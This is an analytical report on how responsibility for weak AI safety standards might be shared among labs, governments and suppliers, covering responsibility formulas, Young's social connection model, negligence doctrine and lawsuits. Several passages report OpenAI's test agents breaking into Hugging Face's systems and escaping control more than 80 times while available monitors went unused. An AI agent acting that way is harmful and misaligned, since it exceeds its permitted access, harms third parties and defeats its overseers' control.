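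| Votes needed, out of 11 | Power of each large lab | Power of each small firm | Responsibility of each large lab after a unanimous vote | Responsibility of each small firm after a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.7% | 10% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 33.3% | 0% | 1/2 | 0 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 10% | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 11 (unanimity) | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

Power and responsibility can move in opposite directions. Compared with the 6-vote rule, unanimity cuts a large lab's power from a third to a fifth, because the lab has to share control with the small firms. But it doubles the lab's responsibility for a weak standard, because the lab could have vetoed it alone.

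Voting power is a poor measure of blame, since it is the same for a lab that proposed a weak standard and for one that voted against it. It is more useful for judging the body's rules before anyone votes. If the large labs chose the 6-vote rule, they could hardly say after an accident that the small firms had shared in the decision. The shares of voting power also sum to 100%, so a body could use them to divide a common cost, such as a fund for independent tests, although the small firms would pay nothing under the 6-vote rule.

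The index treats every order as equally likely, which is unrealistic if companies with similar interests vote together. Three large labs acting as a bloc have 9 votes, enough to pass anything under the first three rules in the table. The small firms can also gain by pooling their 2 votes when 5 or 7 are needed. Together they then have 25% of the power, as much as each large lab, but they still have none when 6 votes are needed.

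### Duties that don't depend on blame

Both formulas apply only to a definite decision. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) deals with harms that no single decision produced. Its main example is the sweatshops that make clothes for Western shops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner at the bottom of the chain can say that rivals would undercut any factory that paid workers more, much as the labs say that rivals would overtake any lab that tested more.

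Young, an American political philosopher, contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility for a past harm to whoever caused it by departing from normal, acceptable behaviour. Her social connection model applies when normal behaviour is itself the problem. Under this model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares a duty to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. They can fulfil that duty only by acting together. A lab that follows a weak shared standard isn't departing from normal behaviour in its industry, so the social connection model applies to it more easily than the liability model does.

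Her theory concerns structural injustice, in which social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others power or wealth. A weak safety standard is a somewhat different wrong, because an AI accident could hurt rich and poor alike. But it resembles structural injustice in that the companies take most of the gains from going faster while the public bears much of the risk.

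In 2005 Young left open how much each participant ought to do. Her answer appeared in 2011, in a book that was unfinished when she died in 2006. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr 2020) condenses it into the closest thing the model has to a formula: an agent has a duty to challenge an unjust process if and only if it takes part in that process, and what it should do depends roughly on the power, privilege, interest and collective ability that come with its position.

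Power is the ability to influence the process. According to a review of *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, privilege matters because privileged people can act and change their habits more easily. Interest is a stake in change, which gives even victims some responsibility. Collective ability is the capacity to organise with others. These four considerations give different results for a leading lab, a small developer and a chip maker such as Nvidia.

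| | Leading lab | Small developer | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Controls its own tests and releases, and writes policies that others copy | Controls little beyond its own models | Supplies computing power that labs need |
| Privilege | Can afford stricter tests and gains from writing its own rules | May run out of money during a long delay | Can profit whichever lab is ahead |
| Interest in change | Mixed: an accident elsewhere could hurt it, but it wants to release quickly | Strong: new restrictions after a large lab's accident could hurt it badly | Weak: a slower race could mean fewer sales |
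| Collective ability | Meets its rivals in the industry forum and has access to officials | Can organise with other small firms and publish objections | Has business ties with many labs and access to officials |

A leading lab has the most demanding duties, such as proposing a stricter common rule and supporting a law that would bind its rivals. A small developer's duty might be to speak up when it finds a weakness in the standard and to join others in pressing for a better one. A chip maker doesn't train the most dangerous models, but it could help governments check how much computing power a lab is using. Such checks could be part of the means of verifying a slowdown that employees of the leading labs asked for in July 2026.

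Young includes victims among those who share responsibility, and Gunnemyr reports the objection that this comes close to blaming them. Young argued that victims know most about the harm and that reforms designed without them often go wrong. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. If Hugging Face has a duty to help improve the rules for testing, that duty comes from what it learned, not from any wrongdoing.

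The most serious objection is that the model lets wrongdoers off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that the model plays down the blame deserved by American voters who chose to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Gunnemyr notes that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought people who put off such a duty for too long can deserve blame. On that view, a lab that supports a common standard in principle for years but never proposes one eventually deserves blame.

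Political theorist Maeve McKeown argues in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* that Young's account of how unjust structures persist can't explain the role of vested interests. Landlords benefit from a housing market that leaves some tenants close to homelessness, so they have a reason to preserve it, while a tenant who campaigns for change may get a bad reference. McKeown's 2024 book revises Young's theory to focus on power, according to *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024). Like landlords, the leading labs have a vested interest, in their case in writing their own rules, and a small developer that depends on their goodwill may hesitate to criticise them.

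Young's defenders reply that blame is often futile. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* argues that punishment leads victims to look for a culprit, though structural injustice has none. Young thought that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to blame. But she meant her model to supplement liability, and she insisted that factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty of crimes.

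This division is sensible, but the leading labs are guilty more often than shoppers are. Young wrote about systems with thousands or millions of participants, whereas a handful of companies wrote the AI industry's standards, and some of their decisions are on record. People can blame a lab in the ordinary way when it knowingly adopts a weak threshold or deletes a promise. Young's model is better for deciding who should repair the standard afterwards, because a company can have a duty to help even if it did nothing wrong.

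Gunnemyr thinks the model is also too narrow. He imagines scientists who live entirely cut off from the world economy but have invented something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories without burdening anyone much. They take no part in the industry, yet surely they ought to help. If the ability to fix a problem can create a duty to do so, then the duty to improve AI safety standards extends beyond the industry, above all to governments.

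### The share that falls on governments

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of how specialists divide this responsibility. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

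The experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that ranged from fraud to dangerous AI capabilities. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of the obligation to act, the ability to act and causal influence on the harm. General-purpose AI developers had median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored as a single group, had 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

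Like the degree of responsibility, these scores are not shares of a fixed total, so a high score for governments doesn't reduce the companies' responsibility. One expert went further than the median and thought governments were more responsible than private companies, because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public".

The result for chip makers is less clear. The study grouped them with cloud companies and data suppliers as "infrastructure providers." Saeri and colleagues describe this category's responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another. They acknowledge that computing power and data bring different responsibilities. The disagreement was also largely about values, such as how much responsibility to give a company that supplies the means of harm but doesn't cause it directly. Young's model is stricter on chip makers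 because it counts their profits and influence as well as their place in the chain of causes.

The study can't show how to divide responsibility between a leading lab and a smaller rival, because it put all developers of general-purpose models in one category. It also measured opinion, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than their colleagues do. Most respondents (79%) came from Europe or North America. But the broad result is consistent with the view of Young, who blamed governments as well as factory owners for sweatshops. She thought American authorities had no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards, but she was more forgiving of some poorer countries, which compete for investment and lack the money for inspectors.

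The same distinction applies to AI. The US federal government has authority over most of the leading labs and could set a binding minimum standard, but the accord it signed with them in September 2026 has no penalties. It might cite competition from other countries as an excuse, as the labs cite competition from one another. A small country that hosts no leading lab has much less power over the labs' standards and a better excuse for not raising them.

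Chockler and Halpern's formula would assign a high degree of responsibility to a government that could have acted but didn't. Suppose the five labs adopt a weak standard 5–0 and a regulator with the power to overrule them does nothing. The regulator alone could have prevented the result, so its degree of responsibility is 1, three times that of each lab. That doesn't make the regulator three times as much to blame, because the labs wrote the standard and may have known far more about its weaknesses. The formula doesn't account for either fact unless one adds knowledge and intention to it.

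Companies can also help cause a government's failure. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation, so the two groups with the most responsibility may both weaken instead of compensating for each other. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none takes it on.

### Influence without a vote

The formulas are hard to apply to SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. His veto was decisive, so his degree of responsibility for stopping the bill was 1. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill but had no vote on it. Their degree would be 0 if he would have vetoed it anyway, and could be as high as 1 if he would have signed it without their opposition. Outsiders don't know which is true, and the governor himself may not be sure.

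Responsibility for the White House accord is even harder to divide. The Shapley–Shubik index can't be calculated without a voting rule, and the companies never voted on the accord. Each decided only whether to sign, and there is no way to know how many refusals would have stopped it. Counting signatures would also miss that Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly shaped the text, had more influence than companies that only signed.

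Young's model can count such influence as a form of power, but it includes no way to measure it. The evidence is mostly in private drafts, messages and conversations, usually controlled by the companies with the most influence. Without that evidence, a rough judgment of who led and who followed is better than a precise percentage of responsibility for each company, which would be misleading.

Informal influence can undermine even a fair voting rule. Under unanimity, each small firm in the five-member body has 20% of the voting power and can veto any proposal. But if only the large labs have the staff and computing power to write a technical standard, the small firms may have to choose between the large labs' draft and no standard.

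## Negligence law when the whole industry is careless

A court hearing a claim for damages starts by asking whether the company the victim sued was careless. It doesn't have to divide responsibility for a weak standard among everyone who shaped it. American lawyers call such carelessness "negligence," and state law mostly governs it.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose again that a lab skips a test for hacking ability to meet a launch date, and its model then wrecks a hospital's records. To win, the hospital has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

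Duty means that the lab owed the hospital reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the general American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has this duty. Breach means that the lab took less care than a reasonable company would have in its place. To prove causation, the hospital must show that the test would probably have prevented the damage, and that damage of this kind was foreseeable. Finally, the hospital must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. It has to bring this claim against the lab because it can't sue the model.

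Industry custom, meaning what companies in a trade usually do, matters mainly in deciding breach. The lab can defend itself by showing that its rivals also skip the test. If they all run it, the hospital can use that against the lab.

### The tugs without radios

The leading American case on careless industry customs is named after a tug, the T.J. Hooper. In March 1928 the Hooper and another tug, the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A radio station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. One northbound tug received a forecast of rising winds and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three others followed it in. The Hooper and the Montrose kept going, and on 10 March two of their barges sank in a gale off New Jersey.

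Both captains had their own radios on board, but neither radio worked. The tug company had not supplied or checked them, and it argued that tug owners did not generally provide radios. The trial judge thought that radios had become customary, but the federal appeals court in New York disagreed, finding that only one line supplied them.

The appeals court nevertheless ruled against the company in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that courts decide what care the law requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy, a concept from maritime law, but lawyers have treated its reasoning as a rule of negligence ever since.

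Hand also had a narrower reason. One line did supply radios, so he could say that it was right and the others were "too slack". This reason may be more useful against AI labs than the famous part of the ruling. For many of the precautions that Stelling and colleagues looked for in safety frameworks, at least one company had made a written promise that its rivals had not. A promise is weaker evidence than a working radio, because the company may not have kept it, but a rival would still find it harder to argue that nobody had thought of the precaution.

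Under the modern American rule, an industry's custom is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care. A jury can find a company careful or careless whether or not it followed that custom.

Courts have long made an exception for doctors. In most malpractice cases, a doctor who did what competent colleagues usually do has not been negligent, partly because jurors can't easily judge medicine for themselves. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient in her early thirties a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, even though specialists did not routinely test people under 40.

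AI labs would have a much weaker case than doctors for the same deference, even though their work is at least as hard for jurors to follow. Doctors need a licence, which they can lose, and they owe a professional duty to their patients. The labs have no equivalent licence, and many of the people their models could hurt are strangers who never agreed to the risk.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

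Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain the tugboat ruling as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the value of the lost cargo. Hand turned this kind of comparison into a formula in a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss, then skipping the precaution is careless when

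B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a lab could spend $20 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.4% to 0.1%.

| | Without extra testing | With extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | $40 million | $10 million |
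| Cost of extra testing | $0 | $20 million |
| Total | $40 million | $30 million |

The testing costs $20 million and saves $30 million in expected loss, so skipping it is careless even if no rival does it. The formula doesn't require unlimited caution. If another $20 million of testing would cut the chance only from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save only $5 million in expected loss, so the lab could reasonably stop.

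The result depends on what counts as a burden. Suppose the extra testing also delays the launch, and $50 million of sales go to a rival. The lab's private burden is then $70 million, more than the $30 million saved. But most of that $50 million has only moved from one company to another, and the customers still get a model. If the formula is meant to measure costs to society, a court should leave out most of the lost sales. Otherwise, labs could use competitive pressure as a legal excuse for careless testing.

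The numbers are also very hard to obtain. Nobody has a record of $10 billion AI accidents that would show how often they happen, and each new model differs from the last. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't easily rule one out. Expert witnesses could probably defend either 0.3 or 0.15 percentage points as the amount by which the extra testing cuts the risk. At 0.15, the testing would prevent only $15 million in expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

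The lab also holds most of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues note that a proposed European directive would have given victims access to documents about high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case is under way, though companies often resist. When California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to his complaint (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

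Some cases are clear without precise numbers. OpenAI, for example, had monitors that it wasn't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The burden of switching them on would have been small compared with almost any plausible estimate of the harm. A jury could find that omission careless without deciding whether the chance of a break-in was 1% or 10%.

Even when the calculation is correct, some victims receive no compensation. If the lab in the example does the extra testing and the 0.1% accident happens anyway, it was not negligent and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay however careful it had been. American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that they should treat advanced AI the same way.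 But the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are generally unlikely to do so under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). For now, most claims will probably depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

### Companies that wrote the custom

The tug owners developed their custom without planning it, but the leading labs have written much of theirs down, which gives it a larger role in court.

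If a model made by one of the White House accord's signatories causes harm, the company can argue in its defense that it met the standards the whole industry had settled on. The argument has some force, because a jury may hesitate to call six large companies careless at once.

But it should have less force than an ordinary custom. Common practice is good evidence of reasonable care when many companies, each spending its own money, have independently reached the same conclusion. If six companies adopt a text that one of them drafted, their agreement is closer to one opinion than six. Custom is also more trustworthy when the people at risk helped shape it. Cargo owners could bargain with tug companies over price and safety, while a hospital has no say in how a lab tests its models.

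Victims can also use a company's written standards against it. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but they don't treat the breach as proof of negligence, since that would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires. A victim of OpenAI's agents could therefore cite the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model like GPT-5.6, and ask why the company hadn't applied them to its tests.

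A precise promise is easier to use against a company than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may advise a lab to write "we may consider" instead of "we will". But if a lab deletes a limit it has already published, the old version can still show that the lab knew of the danger and once thought the precaution practicable, and the lab would have to explain what had changed.

The leading labs' custom may raise the standard that smaller developers have to meet. If every leading lab pays outside experts to attack its models before release, a start-up that can't afford to do so departs from common practice, and lack of money is not usually a defence to negligence. But the formula gives a smaller developer some protection if its model is less dangerous. If the same $20 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.04% to 0.01%, it would reduce the expected harm by only $3 million,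 so skipping it would be reasonable whatever the leading labs do. A start-up whose model is as dangerous as the leading labs' models couldn't use this argument.

### Whether voluntary standards already count

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. Their main example is a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance. The supplement suggests that developers make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

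Courts judge companies by reasonable practice, even where common practice is worse. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's suggestions are good evidence of what is reasonable, because NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for even-handedness. They add that the labs have warned of catastrophic risks and, in the 2023 White House commitments, promised to work through forums for shared standards, with NIST's framework as a named example. They conclude that a lab without a plan to halt is in breach of its duty of care and would be liable for any damage that follows. In 2025 they thought many labs were probably in breach already. Since then four leading labs have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which may make the argument more useful to plaintiffs.

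A promise can matter in court even if it carries no penalty of its own, but its importance here is overstated. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, and a promise to join a forum isn't a promise to follow every suggestion in a document the forum might use. The tugboat ruling also limits the argument, because if courts aren't bound by what companies usually do, they aren't bound by NIST's suggestions either. A jury could give the missing plan a lot of weight or hardly any.

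A victim who proved a breach would still have to show, among other things, that the lab owed a duty to a stranger. If a criminal uses a model to attack the hospital, the lab will argue that it had no duty to control him. American courts traditionally impose such a duty only in special relationships, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner, although a company that increased the danger by its own conduct has a weaker defence. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to secure their plants. The lab's argument hardly helps OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out.

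Causation may be harder to prove. Someone suing over a missing plan to halt must show that a lab with a plan would have used it in time. In the tugboat case this was fairly easy, because other tugs in the same waters had heard the forecast and taken shelter. When an AI agent invents its own method of attack, the link between a company's decision and the harm is less clear, and the harm looks less foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose that courts examine how a system pursued its goals, what it could predict and which safeguards its makers built in, and use this evidence to trace the harm back to human choices. This would help in a case about a badly contained agent, but the plaintiff would still need the records.

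The general duty of care covers physical harm, and American courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely economic losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Many AI accidents could also cause purely economic losses. If a model shut down a payment network for a day, for example, shops would lose sales without suffering any injury or property damage.

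This restriction can remove the incentive that Hand's formula is meant to create. Suppose victims could recover only $2 billion of the $10 billion harm in the example. The extra testing would then reduce the lab's expected damages by $6 million but still cost $20 million. Skipping the testing would still be careless, but a lab that cared only about its own costs would skip it.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

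Hugging Face is the most obvious plaintiff in any case about the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said soon afterwards that it would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Others have sued but have mostly avoided negligence claims.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a public interest law group filed the suit that Duball called a class action. The group is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud statute by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

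The rule against blaming a system's autonomy, which Duball attributed to the Transparency Act, comes from section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove its case. Showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be hardest, because OpenAI says it didn't learn of the break-in until days later. OpenAI may also ask what LASST itself lost, since the computers belonged to somebody else. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

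California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that endangers the community, and of misleading people about its testing. He wants a court to order changes, fine OpenAI $2,500 per violation and take away the profits it made from this conduct. For these claims, he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI injured a particular victim.

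The evidence would still be useful in a negligence case. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also lists earlier incidents involving RubyGems, a software repository, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If OpenAI knew about such incidents before July, it would struggle to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was unforeseeable.

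OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but as a legal defence it resembles the tug company's argument. It could also backfire, because a careful lab should have expected a problem that every lab had identified. OpenAI would do better to show that containing its agents was too difficult or costly at the time, but that is hard to argue because it had monitors it was not using.

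A wider complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It seeks a court order instead of damages. Three other organisations joined the fund as plaintiffs, and LASST is among their lawyers. The plaintiffs cite reports that several of these companies were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of attacks and losses of control. The copy the lawyers posted has no case number, so they may not have filed it in that form.

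The first important negligence rulings may therefore come from cases about chatbots. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman included a negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A San Francisco court has coordinated twelve cases in which users or their families blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and, in some cases, deaths. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed the product out without adequate safety testing, the National Law Review reports. Users have a more direct relationship with the company than strangers do, and a death is more than an economic loss, so these plaintiffs avoid two of the problems that a victim of escaped agents would face. They still have to prove causation.

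### Protection for companies that follow their own rules

Some legislators want to give developers a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, as long as the developers publish specified technical information and haven't been reckless.

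A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, goes further. It would shield frontier developers even from claims over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety and transparency documents and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their model.

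The best argument for a safe harbour is that the present law can penalise companies for being open. A company that publishes a detailed framework gives future plaintiffs far more promises to check than one that publishes little. A safe harbour would reverse this incentive by protecting companies that publish a framework and comply with it. It would also make costs more predictable, which matters most to smaller developers that one large lawsuit could bankrupt.

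In a related proposal, Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of developers certified by a federal body, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the possible harm, so a large enough disaster would leave victims without full compensation.

The main objection is that a company that writes the conditions for its own protection will be tempted to make them easy to meet. Suppose the lab in the earlier example leaves the $20 million of extra testing out of its framework. A jury could still find the omission careless under the tugboat rule, but not under a safe harbour that required only that the lab follow its framework. The lab would save $20 million, and the public's expected loss would be $30 million higher. Its rivals would have good reason to copy the weaker framework.

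An external standard reduces this danger. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. A business can't qualify for the defence merely by following rules it invented. AI has no equally mature standard for containing agents or measuring dangerous abilities, and the leading labs would probably write much of any such standard.

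Legislators could instead have courts presume that a compliant company took reasonable care, unless the victim shows that the company knew its precautions were inadequate. The emails in which two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would be evidence of such knowledge.

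## Making several companies pay for the same harm

Evidence that a lab knew its precautions were inadequate helps a victim sue that lab. It usually doesn't help against rivals that followed the same weak standard, because American courts normally make a company pay only for harm its own conduct or product caused. A victim may still want to sue the rivals, since one lab may be unable to pay for a large disaster. If several labs wrote the standard together, making only one of them pay also gives the others little reason to improve it.

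Courts have found a few ways to hold several companies liable for the same harm. Most lead to joint and several liability, under which each defendant owes the victim the whole sum. The victim can collect everything from whichever company has the money, and that company can then ask the others for their shares. Many states have limited this rule since the 1980s, partly because it can make a company that was only slightly at fault pay for almost everything.

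### Copying rivals and agreeing with them

Under the doctrine of concert of action, everyone who takes part in a dangerous joint activity is liable for the harm it does. *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), a federal ruling about blasting caps, cites an early example. In 1896, after a horse race in a crowded street ended in a collision, a New York court made both riders pay, including the one who hadn't hit anybody, because the race had created the danger.

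In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a harmful drug, the Supreme Court of California listed three ways in which a company can be liable for harm that another company did:

- It does something wrongful together with the other company or as part of a common plan.
- It knows that the other company is breaching a duty, and gives it substantial help or encouragement.
- It gives the other company substantial help in doing the harm, and its own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim.

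Civil conspiracy overlaps with the first of these. The victim has to prove that the companies agreed to do something wrongful, that at least one of them did it, and that harm followed. The agreement can be tacit, and everyone who joined it owes the full damages.

Copying a rival is not enough to make a company liable for harm the rival causes. Judith Sindell, who brought the California case, complained that drug makers had relied on one another's tests and marketing methods. The court replied that companies in every industry do this, and that if it counted as concert of action, almost any manufacturer would be liable for its whole industry's defective products. A lab that copies a vague danger threshold from Anthropic's safety framework is therefore not liable for Anthropic's accidents. But if the two labs agreed not to isolate their tests properly because it would slow them down, they would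 have a common plan.

Even then the victim might lose, because the California court thought it "dubious" that companies could be liable for encouraging each other under a tacit understanding not to do something, and most of the labs' shared failures are omissions. The White House accord doesn't help a victim much either. It is an open agreement, but it is an agreement to add controls, and a victim would need evidence that the companies had also agreed to leave something important out.

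The horse race case probably isn't a useful precedent for people harmed by the race between AI labs, because the riders were taking part in one activity together, while the labs are competing for customers, as companies normally do. The California court also pointed out that the earlier cases mostly concerned a few people who injured one victim within a short time.

The rule about substantial help might apply to a company that supplies a careless lab, since a chip maker or a rival that sells the lab computing capacity certainly helps it. But the supplier would be liable under this rule only if it knew that the lab was breaching its duty, and general worries about AI safety wouldn't count as knowing that.

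### The makers of blasting caps

Blasting caps are small detonators that set off dynamite. Between 1955 and 1959, they injured thirteen children in twelve accidents across ten states. The caps carried no warning, and the explosions often destroyed the markings that identified the manufacturer. The children sued the industry's trade association and six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry.

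According to the complaint, accident statistics the companies collected through the association showed between 86 and 137 such accidents a year. The companies had also considered printing a warning on each cap, rejected the idea together, and lobbied against laws that would have required one.

In 1972, Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that the children might be able to hold the companies jointly liable by showing that the companies had jointly controlled the risk. The children could do this by proving an explicit agreement about safety, or parallel behaviour from which a jury could infer a tacit agreement. If nobody could tell which company had made a cap, it might even be enough that the companies had independently followed the same industry standard.

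He also described a related theory, enterprise liability, which treats an industry as a single enterprise that should bear the costs of the dangers it creates. To use this theory, the children would have to show that the companies were jointly aware of the danger and jointly able to reduce it. Weinstein stressed that the theory suited small industries, because it might be fair to five or ten producers but very unfair to thousands.

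If the children also proved that one of the six had probably made each cap, and that all six had been careless in much the same way at about the same time, the burden of proof would shift to the companies, and each would have to show that it hadn't made the cap.

In *Sindell*, the California court refused to apply Weinstein's approach to the drug industry because about 200 companies had made the drug, they hadn't delegated safety work to a trade association, and the government had largely set the standards they followed. None of these reasons would protect the leading labs. There are only a few of them, they work on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, and no American agency sets their standards as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

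Weinstein wanted evidence about how the association made decisions, what accident information it gathered and how it lobbied. The Forum's members have agreed to share information about threats, and they can work together quickly when they share an interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to extract results from their models. A victim could cite this to show that the labs can act jointly, though they can agree more easily on protecting their products from copying than on slowing their tests.

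A companion case that Weinstein decided in the same ruling makes it harder to hold several AI labs liable for the same harm. Three families knew which company had made the cap that injured their children, but each also sued a second manufacturer. Weinstein dismissed the additional claims because he saw no need for a new and burdensome theory when an ordinary claim against the maker would do. Someone harmed by OpenAI's agents also knows which company to sue. The judge's reason would be weaker if the lab that did the harm couldn't pay for it.

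His approach would help most if nobody outside the labs could tell which model had caused the harm. Suppose criminals use an unidentified model to write software that shuts down a hospital, and the labs had jointly decided not to screen for such requests. A court could require each lab to show that its model wasn't responsible. Unlike the makers of blasting caps, the labs could often do this from their records. The joint claim would then mainly serve to make the labs disclose those records, so that the victim would know whom to sue.

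When the labs are accused of making a careless decision together, it matters less whose model caused the harm. This makes *Hall* a better fit than *Sindell* for a weak standard written by a forum or a small group of companies. But *Hall* is a weak precedent because it was a preliminary ruling by a trial judge, who did not decide whether the companies were liable, and few courts have followed it.

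Such claims might also discourage labs from working together on safety. Weinstein wrote that joint liability shouldn't count as punishment for forming an industry association, since courts review an industry's safety practices whether or not it is organised. That is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a lab to stay away from industry association meetings.

### Paying by market share

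Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Sindell later developed a tumour and needed constant monitoring for cancer. Roughly 200 manufacturers had made DES using the same formula, and by then nobody could find out which of them had made her mother's pills.

California already had a rule for two careless hunters who fire in the same direction when only one of them hits the victim. Each hunter has to pay unless he can prove that the shot wasn't his. But in the case that set this rule, both hunters were in court. Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 drug companies, so the company that made her mother's pills might not have been among them.

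The court therefore created market-share liability. The victim must sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the product, and show that the product was defective or the companies were careless. Each company then pays a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the product that did the harm. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a single company's 10% of the market was not a substantial share.

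Suppose a victim suffers $100 million of harm and sues companies A, B and C, which have 40%, 30% and 20% of the market. The companies with the other 10% have closed.

| | Payment by market share | Joint and several liability, if the victim collects from A |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | $40 million | $100 million at first, $50 million after B and C repay their shares |
| **B** | $30 million | $30 million |
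| **C** | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Victim's remaining loss** | $10 million | Nothing |

If C also goes bankrupt, a victim paid by market share loses $30 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim still collects the full amount, and A pays $70 million. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the victim or the remaining companies bear the loss when a company is missing or bankrupt. In 1988, the Supreme Court of California confirmed that each DES maker owed only its own share.

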